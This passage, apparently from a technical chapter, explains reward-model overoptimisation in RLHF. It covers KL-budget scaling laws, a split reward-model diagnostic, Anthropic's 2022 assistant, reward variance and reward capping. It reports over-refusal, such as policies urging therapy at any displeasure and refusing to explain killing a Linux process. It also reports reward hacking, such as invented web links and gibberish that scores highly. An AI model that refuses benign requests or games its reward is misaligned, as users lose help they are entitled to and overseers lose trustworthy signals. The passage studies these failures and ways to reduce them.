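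Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on those stories at every size, yet they produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The safer conclusion is that accuracy on existing stories didn't predict how well a judge would do on the stories that training produced, not that reasoning makes judges worse. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold judge itself answers without reasoning, so it may share errors with the judges that did better. A limited follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive.

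### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they argue that the achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

The proof uses a deliberately simple model with a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each response is eligible for a given prompt with probability p. The comparisons provide some information about the rewards, while the reference policy selects responses independently of the rewards. The proof limits the gain in two separate ways.

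The budget gives one limit. Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen response has mean μ and normal tails. A standard inequality states that the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old one plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Setting f to t times the reward's excess over μ, for any positive t, and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + ts²/2

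The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K). This is the same straight line in √KL as before.

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons can mention at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. On average at most 2pM of the mentioned responses are eligible for a given prompt, so no policy can do better than always picking the best of them. The maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number, which gives

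gain ≤ s√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

To show that a policy can get close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and rank them by comparing every pair. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the eligible responses at random and picks the highest-ranked. Picking one out of e^K adds at most K nats of KL divergence, and the gain is again close to the maximum of many normal draws. Noisy labels make the gain smaller, but it grows in the same way.

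Because of the logarithm, quality improves slowly as data is added. If every response is eligible, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit from 3.77s to 5.16s, a 37% improvement with 500 times as much data. Doubling √log M would require going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

The formula also implies that the budget K should grow in step with log M. If K grows more slowly, the policy underfits because it leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused. Faster growth risks overoptimisation, because the comparisons contain no reliable information to guide the extra optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing K by roughly 1.2 to 2.3 nats, a range that arises because the upper and lower bounds imply budgets that differ by a factor of two.

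The warning about overoptimisation rests on experiments with real, imperfect proxies. The theorem does not imply that quality falls, because the policy in its proof uses an ideal proxy, the expected gold reward given the comparisons. Maximising this proxy never lowers the expected gold reward, and beyond log M the gain would only stop growing.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of their law. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold rewards, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts, the researchers drew 8,192 responses each from a fixed model. They then applied best-of-N, or reweighted the responses by exp(r/λ), and recorded the highest mean gold reward at any strength of optimisation. Finally they fitted several two-parameter curves to the peaks from ten sizes of dataset. Four of their ten settings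 give a fair picture of the fits, measured by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit:

| Proxy size | Labels | Optimisation | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

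The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They hardly distinguish √log M from log M, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons a graph of one against the other deviates from a straight line by at most about 4% of its range. Log M fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The difference in fit was statistically significant for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but in none of the four settings with the smallest proxy. The main reason to prefer √log M is the theory.

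Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons, because the researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. No people judged the answers, and the researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training one. They also took the best K for each M instead of varying the two together, so the experiments don't test the full formula. Reinforcement learning uses up KL divergence much faster than best-of-N, so applying a KL budget from these experiments to a PPO run is risky.

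### Why the proxy reward cannot locate the peak

The training reward curve does not show when quality starts to fall. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes how a run looks healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, while other evaluations peak and decline.

The rise in proxy reward follows from the methods themselves. In best-of-N, an extra candidate can never lower the highest proxy reward in the batch, so the mean of that highest reward cannot fall as N grows. The mean proxy reward of an exactly optimised policy also cannot fall as λ shrinks, as the derivatives in the three-answer example showed. Both results would hold whether the reward model were perfect or gave all its highest scores to nonsense.

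A slowdown in the proxy reward's rise is no better as a warning. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy curves were nearly linear in √KL, with a slight bend, and couldn't find a formula that predicted them well. The peak depends on α and β for the gold reward, and a developer can't determine either from the proxy curve. In the best-of-N illustration, policies at 1 and 9 nats have the same gold gain of 0.45, but a developer who saw only the proxy reward would prefer the one at 9 nats.

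Even an extremely high proxy reward does not guarantee high true utility. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper published by FAR.AI, finds that loosening the KL penalty can raise true utility without limit if very large errors in the reward are sufficiently rare. If they are more common, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

To find the peak, the developer needs judgements from a source other than the proxy at several points in the run. For best-of-N, R/d = α − βd, so plotting each measured gain divided by d against d should give a straight line with intercept α and slope −β. With the invented values, gains of 0.2625 at d = 0.5 and 0.45 at d = 1 are enough to predict the peak at 4 nats. For reinforcement learning, the horizontal axis is log d instead.

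Early measurements have to be very precise to predict the peak. If noise turned the second gain into 0.48, the predicted peak would move from 4 nats to 10, well past the true one. Human judgements are rarely that precise. With 1,000 comparisons, a preference rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. It is safer to save checkpoints, continue training until judged quality has clearly fallen, and go back to the best checkpoint. If the KL penalty works like early stopping, this uses some extra computing time but does not reduce quality.

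## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: both failures in one training run

Human judgements of many checkpoints are slow and expensive to collect. While building a chat assistant at the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a cheaper check that needs no new labels. Their paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also describes policies that they came to believe had been optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

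### The split test

The researchers split their preference comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, called the train model and the test model. They optimised the policy against only the train model and scored its responses with both. If the train score rises faster than the test score, the policy has probably learned to exploit errors specific to the train model.

The full dataset contained about 140,000 comparisons, and the main pair of reward models had 52 billion parameters each. The researchers subtracted each model's mean score on a held-out set to make the scores comparable. The scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, after which the train model gave the policy higher scores than the test model did. Replies were at most 32 tokens long, so 150,000 samples is not a stopping point for other runs.

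A gap between the scores shows that some of the reward has become spurious, but quality may still be rising more slowly than the train score. A falling test score would be better evidence of overoptimisation. The test may also overestimate the problem, since a reward model trained on half the data probably has more errors to exploit than one trained on all of it.

Larger reward models were more robust to optimization, as in the gold-reward experiments. Bai and colleagues tried seven sizes, from 13 million parameters upwards. When they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size, the smaller policies eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. At every policy size, the training and test scores agreed early in training and diverged later. Some runs with small policies were unstable, probably because nearly all the comparisons involved replies from 52-billion-parameter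 models, which write differently from small policies.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two reward models may have errors in common, like the proxy and gold models in the earlier experiments. The scores of a response can be written as

r_train = q + b + e₁

r_test = q + b + e₂

where q is its true quality, b is an error that both reward models make, and e₁ and e₂ are errors peculiar to each. The gap is e₁ − e₂. Optimisation against the train model favours responses with a high e₁, which widens the gap, but b cancels out. In the three-answer example, both halves of the data would probably teach the same excessive weight on the irrelevant feature. Both reward models would then score C at 0.64, and the gap would be zero even as mean true quality fell to 0.4.

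Labellers' habits are a likely source of such shared errors. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies that contained web links, even when the links didn't work. Those choices would appear in both halves of the data, so a policy that invented links could raise both scores.

Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of the final policies from different points in training. The policies improved significantly by this measure, but less than the reward model predicted. Reward hacking explains only part of the shortfall. A significant share arose because the reward model had scored single replies at the end of existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies.

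### Why reward grows with √KL

In all of these runs, as in the gold-reward experiments, the proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL for much of training. Bai and colleagues explain this with a series expansion, which takes only a few lines to write out. Suppose training changes the probability of each response from π_ref(y) to π_ref(y)·(1 + εh(y)), where ε is small and h averages zero under the reference policy. The mean reward then changes by ε·Cov(r, h). The KL divergence is about ½ε²·Var(h), because its first-order terms cancel. Eliminating ε gives

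reward gain ≈ ρ·s·√(2·KL)

where s is the standard deviation of the reward and ρ is the correlation between r and h. With ρ = 1, this is the line that normally distributed rewards produced in the previous section. A lower ρ means that training has spent some of its KL divergence on changes that don't affect the reward.

Strictly, the expansion holds only when the KL divergence is far below 1 nat, and Bai and colleagues report just that theirs was typically below 100. At larger divergences, the straight line may come more from a roughly normal distribution of scores. Bai and colleagues suggest using the line for forecasting because the lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel, so a small model's run might predict a larger model's reward, though not its quality.

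### Too cautious and not helpful enough

Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues write that they "now believe" these policies over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

Anthropic's researchers scored a 52-billion-parameter policy's answers to held-out prompts throughout training. On red-teaming prompts, in which crowdworkers try to provoke harmful replies, the policy's mean score reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data. On helpfulness prompts it stayed well within the usual range, so the researchers think the policy was probably under-optimised on those prompts.

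These scores are proxy rewards, so they support the diagnosis only weakly. A middling helpfulness score leaves room for improvement, but doesn't prove that the reward model could have guided the policy to a higher one. The upper tail of harmlessness scores may also have been easy to reach, because the data contained few good replies to red-teaming. The therapy answers are more convincing evidence of reward hacking, since they greatly limited the policies' usefulness.

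### How the labels and prompts produced this

Anthropic collected the two kinds of comparison separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the assistant and chose the more harmful reply. In both cases, the conversation continued from the chosen reply, so the helpfulness conversations tended to improve and the harmlessness conversations got worse. Beyond the first turn, the policies never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like.

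The reward model could still learn that refusing is better than helping to plan a bank robbery. But a reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough to get a very good score, and the policy only had to recognise harmful requests to use it. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to act as what they called a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it. Their data did little to teach the reward model to score such a reply above a bare refusal.

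Anthropic's researchers asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful reply so that the crowdworkers could fully explore the assistant's weaknesses. In early trials, some crowdworkers found it confusing to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful reply, and this often led to errors in the data.

The reward model may also have helped refusals spread to harmless questions. Bai and colleagues suggest that it may first classify a conversation as a request for help or an attack, and score the reply by a different standard for each. The policy would then get a high score for evading a mildly sensitive question that resembles an attack. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data did far worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa, so the two standards did conflict. Larger reward models learned better from a mixture of the two kinds of data. Raising the weight on harmlessness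 data from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest reward model and 1.5% for the largest.

The mix of prompts added to the problem. Many of the prompts for reinforcement learning came from the comparison data, and the first dataset had almost as many red-teaming comparisons (42,000) as helpfulness ones (44,000). A policy trained on prompts in those proportions would spend nearly half its training on prompts where an easy refusal scores well.

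Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by raising the share of helpfulness prompts. They also checked how often their final policy gave the better of two replies a higher probability. On harmlessness comparisons, this didn't seem to improve during training, and they suspect the larger share of helpfulness prompts was the reason. The final assistant was still sometimes evasive. It declined to say who the most beautiful person was, though it gave a full answer when asked whether people with mental illness are crazy.

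### Why one setting could not repair both

A longer run would have given the policy more practice at being helpful but also more opportunity to exaggerate its caution, and a shorter run would have given it less of both. An invented example illustrates how much quality can be lost to this tradeoff. Suppose the policy moves the same distance d = √KL on both kinds of prompt, and true quality changes by 0.4d − 0.2d² on sensitive prompts and by 0.6d − 0.1d² on ordinary ones.

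| Distance d | Change on sensitive prompts | Change on ordinary prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The best single distance gives a total of 0.83. Stopping at 1 on sensitive prompts and 3 on ordinary ones would give 1.10.

Changing the mix of prompts allows the two distances to differ. The mix would not affect an exactly optimised policy, because the exact solution for each prompt depends only on the scores of responses to that prompt. It matters in practice because training is incomplete and because learning from one prompt changes the answers to others. The weak helpfulness more plausibly came from too little training on helpfulness prompts than from the KL penalty, which was probably too small to cause it. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, so a divergence of 100 nats reduced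 the reward by only 0.1 points, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

However, no mix of prompts could teach the policy to negotiate if the reward model did not reward negotiating. Teaching it to negotiate would require different labels, and Bai and colleagues planned to have crowdworkers choose the best available reply to harmful requests.

### Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves

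New comparisons can reduce both underfitting and reward hacking. They correct errors in the reward model that a policy would otherwise exploit, as in the summarisation experiment. Comparisons between good replies from a stronger policy also teach the reward model finer distinctions, which gives the next policy more to learn.

Bai and colleagues collected such data over about five weeks. Roughly every week, they had crowdworkers compare replies from their best policy, added the results to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Since reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, they had crowdworkers talk to several policy snapshots at once.

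Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to the earlier ones, but the new policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison on helpfulness alone. They trained one policy with a reward model that had learned from about 44,000 comparisons in the first dataset. They trained a second with a reward model that had learned from the same number, split into about 15,000 each from the first dataset, best-of-N samples and the new policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain didn't come merely from having more data.

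The final reward model was less accurate at comparing the improved replies. It ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly in the first dataset, 70% among best-of-N samples and 67% among replies from the new policies. The new data contained 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming ones, so they couldn't add the missing examples of good replies to harmful requests.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested more directly how repeated collection affects overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, they simulated four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 410-million-parameter policy. After one round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, provided that each round restarted from the original supervised model. This held even when the amount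 of data per round stayed constant, although pooling the data from all rounds worked best. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation always remained.

Policies that continued from the previous round instead of restarting couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation, so their mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues note that restarting limits how much a policy can gain from continued training, so it is safer against reward hacking but carries some risk of underfitting.

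### Over-refusal since 2022

Researchers now call this failure over-refusal, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines as denying a request that sounds harmful but is benign. The best-known example is from 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program). *RLHF Book* attributes such refusals largely to an overly cautious period of development, not to a limit of RLHF, and says the story faded quickly. But *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) reports that safety training still often makes models refuse harmless requests.

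One change since 2022 is that developers now reward good refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives in place of bare refusals. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that the company used for GPT-5. One reward model scores a reply's helpfulness h and another its safety s, both from 0 to 1, and on safety-related prompts the policy receives

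r = h · s

An unsafe reply with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe reply with s = 1 gets a reward equal to its helpfulness, h, which includes indirect help such as a clear explanation or a safe alternative. To use invented scores, a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, while an equally safe but informative refusal with h = 0.6 gets 0.6. If the reward were the average of h and s, the bare refusal would get 0.55, and training would put much less pressure on the policy to improve on it. Anthropic's hostage negotiator would score well under a reward that multiplies h and s.

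Yuan and colleagues compared this method with training on refusals, using two models that differed only in their safety training. External reviewers judged 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. OpenAI's automated grading found small gains in helpfulness on benign prompts and the largest gain on malicious ones, but on malicious prompts the grading scale gave hard refusals the lowest mark. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the method improves refusals than that it reduces unnecessary ones. The helpfulness score also comes from a learned reward model, which a policy could learn to exploit.

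A model trained on several rewards can still over-optimize one of them. Kim and Kumar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to explore harmful interpretations in its reasoning before giving a safe answer, and included harmless prompts so that it would not refuse everything. When they applied the sum of the reasoning and answer rewards to the whole output, the safety of the answers levelled off early. The reasoning kept becoming more harmful, well beyond what the task needed, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the output made training more stable. They report that the resulting model balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size.

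## The spread of reward scores: accurate models that teach slowly, and capped rewards

In the cases so far, policies went wrong mainly because a reward model ranked some bad responses above good ones. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still cause underfitting if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy usually produces. Wider gaps between scores speed up learning, but they also speed up reward hacking wherever the ranking is wrong. Some researchers therefore narrow these gaps by capping the reward.

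### Why close scores slow the policy down

Reinforcement learning raises the mean score by following its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise it fastest. For one prompt, the mean score is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all responses. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), so

∇E[r] = E[r(y)·∇log π(y)]

The probabilities always sum to 1, which makes ∇log π(y) average zero over the policy's responses. Subtracting the mean score r̄ therefore changes nothing:

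∇E[r] = E[(r(y) − r̄)·∇log π(y)]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

‖∇E[r]‖ ≤ √Var(r) · √E‖∇log π(y)‖²

The first factor is the standard deviation of the scores over the policy's own responses, so if those scores are nearly equal, the gradient is nearly zero. The second factor doesn't depend on the reward model. Responses that the policy almost never gives have little effect on the standard deviation, even if they score much higher. For example, a response with a probability of one in a million that scores a full point above everything else adds only about a millionth to the variance. The KL penalty can't make up for the small gradient. It has no gradient at the start of training, when the KL divergence is at its minimum, and later it pulls the policy back toward its starting point.

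In the three-answer example, suppose a different reward model gave A 0.51, B 0.50 and C 0.49. It would rank all three correctly, whereas Gans's reward model puts C first. But the accurate model's scores over the reference policy's answers have a standard deviation of only 0.005, against 0.070 for Gans's. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the policy starts to move from B to A at a rate proportional to the gap between their scores, which is 0.01 under the accurate model and 0.14 under Gans's. True quality therefore rises about 14 times as fast at first under Gans's model. With enough optimisation and a tiny λ, the accurate model would lead to A and Gans's to C, so Gans's would be better for a short run and the accurate model for a long one.

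Rescaling the scores to a standard spread would fix this case, but it wouldn't help if the reward model scored gibberish at −5 and competent answers between 0.9 and 1. Its scores would look well spread over a broad set of responses, but most of that spread would come from the gap between gibberish and competent answers. A weak policy that often wrote gibberish would learn quickly from these scores, while a competent policy would learn very little.

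### A lower limit on training time

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective also shrink when the variance is low. For any chosen gain in mean reward, the training time t satisfies

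t ≥ c·V^(−1/3)

Here V is the variance of the scores under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The constant c depends on the size of the gain, λ, the maximum length of a response, and how strongly the network's outputs change with its parameters. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The limit applies to the mean of any reward, including the gold reward, because a policy that hardly changes can't improve by any measure.

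The theorem covers ordinary language models that generate one token at a time, but it assumes scores between −1 and 1, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Real training estimates the gradient from samples. Common optimisers such as Adam also adjust each step to the recent size of the gradient, which should offset some of the slowness. The theorem guarantees slow training when variance is low, but high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

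A second theorem compares two reward models for a simplified policy in which every response has its own parameter. For any initial policy, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in gold reward. They also construct a fast one that scores a single good response far above all the others and puts the rest in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, the fast one ranks only 0.2% of pairs correctly, yet the policy soon learns to give the good response, provided that response was not too rare initially. These are extreme constructions, and Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models aren't inherently worse for training. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

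Best-of-N doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 works as well as a lead of 1. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. If the close scores are in the right order, the policy has underfitted, because best-of-N can find the better responses and the reward model could therefore have supported more quality than the policy gained. If noise decides the order, the reward model limits quality.

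### What happened in training

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on pairs of responses that ArmoRM had labelled, and varied how many prompts had pairs written by the policy itself. For the other prompts, they used responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by various other models. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together but kept in the same order. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring the variance.

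| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own responses | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own responses | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
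| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy for six passes over the prompts with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each response's score with the average for other responses to the same prompt. The squeezed reward model ranked every pair correctly, but gold reward rose significantly more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes, one of the flawed proxies raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself did. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies, and in some cases fell because of reward hacking.

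After one pass, the variance of the scores correlated with the gain in proxy reward (0.98) and the gain in gold reward (0.83). Accuracy correlated negatively with both, but that doesn't mean much, because there were only a handful of reward models and Razin and colleagues had deliberately built one with perfect accuracy and low variance. They note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models.

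The five trained proxies don't separate the effect of spread from the effect of accuracy either. Proxies trained on more of the policy's own responses had both higher reward variance and higher accuracy on those responses, so either could explain why some taught better. The squeezed reward model is better evidence for the effect of spread, because inaccuracy can't explain why it teaches slowly.

Accuracy still mattered in two ways. The more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the initial policy. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer who relied on the last column of the table would have chosen the reward model at 76.2%, which was the worst of the five for this policy.

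### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

A reward model can give one policy widely spread scores and another nearly equal ones. Razin and colleagues base a third theorem on this, using a simple construction. Two reward models each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes gives the first model's high-scoring response learns quickly from that model. It learns hardly anything from the second, because it almost never gives the response that would earn the high score. A policy with the opposite tendencies learns faster from the second reward model. The theorem gives all the policies the same initial gold reward, so the result doesn't depend on one policy starting out better than another.

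The effect appeared in practice with four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward models scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 on RewardBench, a benchmark of ranking accuracy. The one that produced the highest gold reward depended on the initial policy and wasn't always the most accurate. Choosing a reward model by spread alone can also fail. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but its inaccuracy kept that gain from becoming a higher gold reward.

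The same dependence probably holds within a single run. As a policy improves, it stops giving the responses that its reward model could easily tell apart, and the remaining ones are closer in score. A policy that learned quickly at the start may then learn slowly, even if the reward model still ranks responses correctly. This is an inference from the theory, though it fits Bai and colleagues' observation that the replies of improved policies were harder for their reward model to rank. This possible slowdown gives developers another reason to collect new comparisons during training.

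### Other accurate reward models that taught badly

Before Razin and colleagues offered an explanation, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that more accurate reward models don't always train better policies. They trained small T5 language models to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They saved reward models at many stages of training, with test accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. Then they ran PPO with each reward model and scored the resulting policies with separate, highly accurate reward models. Reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies on all three tasks.

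Chen and colleagues suggest that overly accurate reward models lead to overfitting. This is odd, because they measured accuracy on test data, where ordinary overfitting would have lowered accuracy. The spread of reward scores is another possible explanation, but their results only partly support it. The best reward model gave more variable scores than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality. They also measured variability over the course of training, whereas the theorem concerns how scores vary across the initial policy's responses to each prompt.

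The result has other possible explanations. The less accurate reward models were probably mostly earlier checkpoints, and an underfitted reward model can restrain the policy. The separate reward models that judged the results were only 70% to 78% accurate. Searching many checkpoints for the best policy will also sometimes pick a run that did well by chance. All the experiments used one dataset and one reward-model architecture, so they support the claim that accuracy is an incomplete guide more strongly than the claim that moderate accuracy is best.

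A more recent version of the paradox concerns reward models that reason in words before giving a verdict. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) states that on validation tasks these models beat ones that answer directly, but that the advantage shrinks and often reverses when the models are used to train a policy. The survey cites an anonymous 2025 version of the story-writing study by Raychev and colleagues for this.

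Spread can't explain this reversal as it does the squeezed reward model's results, because the judges only chose between two stories and the policy learned which story won but not by how much. The runs look more like reward hacking. Policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for the others. With the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, while two smaller policies were still near their best at the end. Larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues caution that the curves don't identify the cause.

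One of their side experiments resembles the accuracy paradox more closely. They saved a reasoning judge at several points as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy with each version. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version did. But the gold judge's ratings may not be a good guide to quality here. In one setting where the judge that answered directly did better, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line.

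Other work suggests that reasoning does help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with judges that didn't reason showed severe reward hacking, while those trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to a larger gold judge. The improvement was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. That could mean the policies learned to write better answers or found a trick that worked on both judges.

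How a reasoning judge is trained may matter more than whether it reasons. Raychev and colleagues rewarded their judges only for correct verdicts, and they hypothesize that a judge could therefore learn reasoning that happened to fit the training stories but failed on new ones. *R-Align* (2026) provides some support. A policy trained with a reasoning reward model that had been rewarded only for correct verdicts scored 47.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. When the reward model's training also checked its reasoning, the policy scored 75.4. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the scores were 58.3 and 64.2.

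### Capping the reward

If large gaps between scores speed up both learning and hacking, a developer might want large gaps at first and small ones later. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a simple way to do this, which they call Preference As Reward (PAR). For each prompt, they also draw M responses from the reference policy and score them with the same reward model. The policy's reward is then

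r_PAR = average over m of σ(r − r_ref,m)

where r is the score of the policy's response, r_ref,m is the score of the m-th reference response, and σ is the same sigmoid function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Each term is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the policy's response to that reference response. The reward always lies between 0 and 1. At the start of training the difference r − r_ref is near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, and as the policy pulls ahead the curve flattens out.

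Fu and colleagues noticed that ordinary PPO began to produce worse responses once the proxy reward passed a threshold, around 6 in their main experiment. Capping rewards at a fixed value reduced the problem, and so did a larger KL penalty. They also give a second reason for a cap. PPO trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the reward from a partly written response. Very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, and its mistakes make the policy's updates erratic.

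They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a reward model that had about 70% accuracy on test data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results. They compared PAR with ordinary PPO and seven other methods:

- WARM averages the parameters of several reward models.
- ODIN gives the reward model a separate output for length and ignores it when training the policy.
- Reg penalises large scores while the reward model is being trained.
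- Meanstd subtracts the running mean of the scores and divides by their running standard deviation.
- Clip cuts off scores more than one standard deviation from the running mean.
- Minmax rescales scores to run from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest so far.
- LSC uses the logarithm of a sigmoid instead of the sigmoid.

The next table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, corrected for length. The first column of results is for the policy after one pass over the training prompts. The second is for the checkpoint from that pass with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

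| Method | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Reg | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Meanstd | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Clip | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Minmax | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| LSC | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The policy trained with ordinary PPO ended up writing gibberish. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". The policy trained with PAR was the best at the end and stayed good through a second pass, during which the policies trained with WARM and Minmax deteriorated.

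The last column shows that all the methods reached similar quality at some point, and ordinary PPO's best checkpoint was as good as PAR's. PAR's final policy scored 1.4 points higher than its supposed best checkpoint, which suggests how noisy the selection was. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't improve peak performance. Instead, it gives developers a longer period in which they can stop training and still get a good policy. A developer who saved checkpoints and judged them carefully could have done about as well without PAR.

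This makes sense, because the sigmoid never changes which of two responses scores higher. In the three-answer example, C would still come first. A cap also only loosely limits how far the policy can move. With rewards between 0 and 1, the exact solution can change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to exp(1/λ). Fu and colleagues set λ to 0.005, so that factor is e^200. The cap therefore slows reward hacking without preventing it, and Fu and colleagues expect hacking to appear if training goes on long enough.

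Some of the benefit may also come from an effectively stronger KL penalty. Around zero, the sigmoid makes the differences between scores about four times smaller, which has the same effect on the exact solution as making λ four times larger. Results at a single λ can't separate this effect from that of the cap. Minmax also shrinks the scores, but linearly, and it was the second-best method at the end of training.

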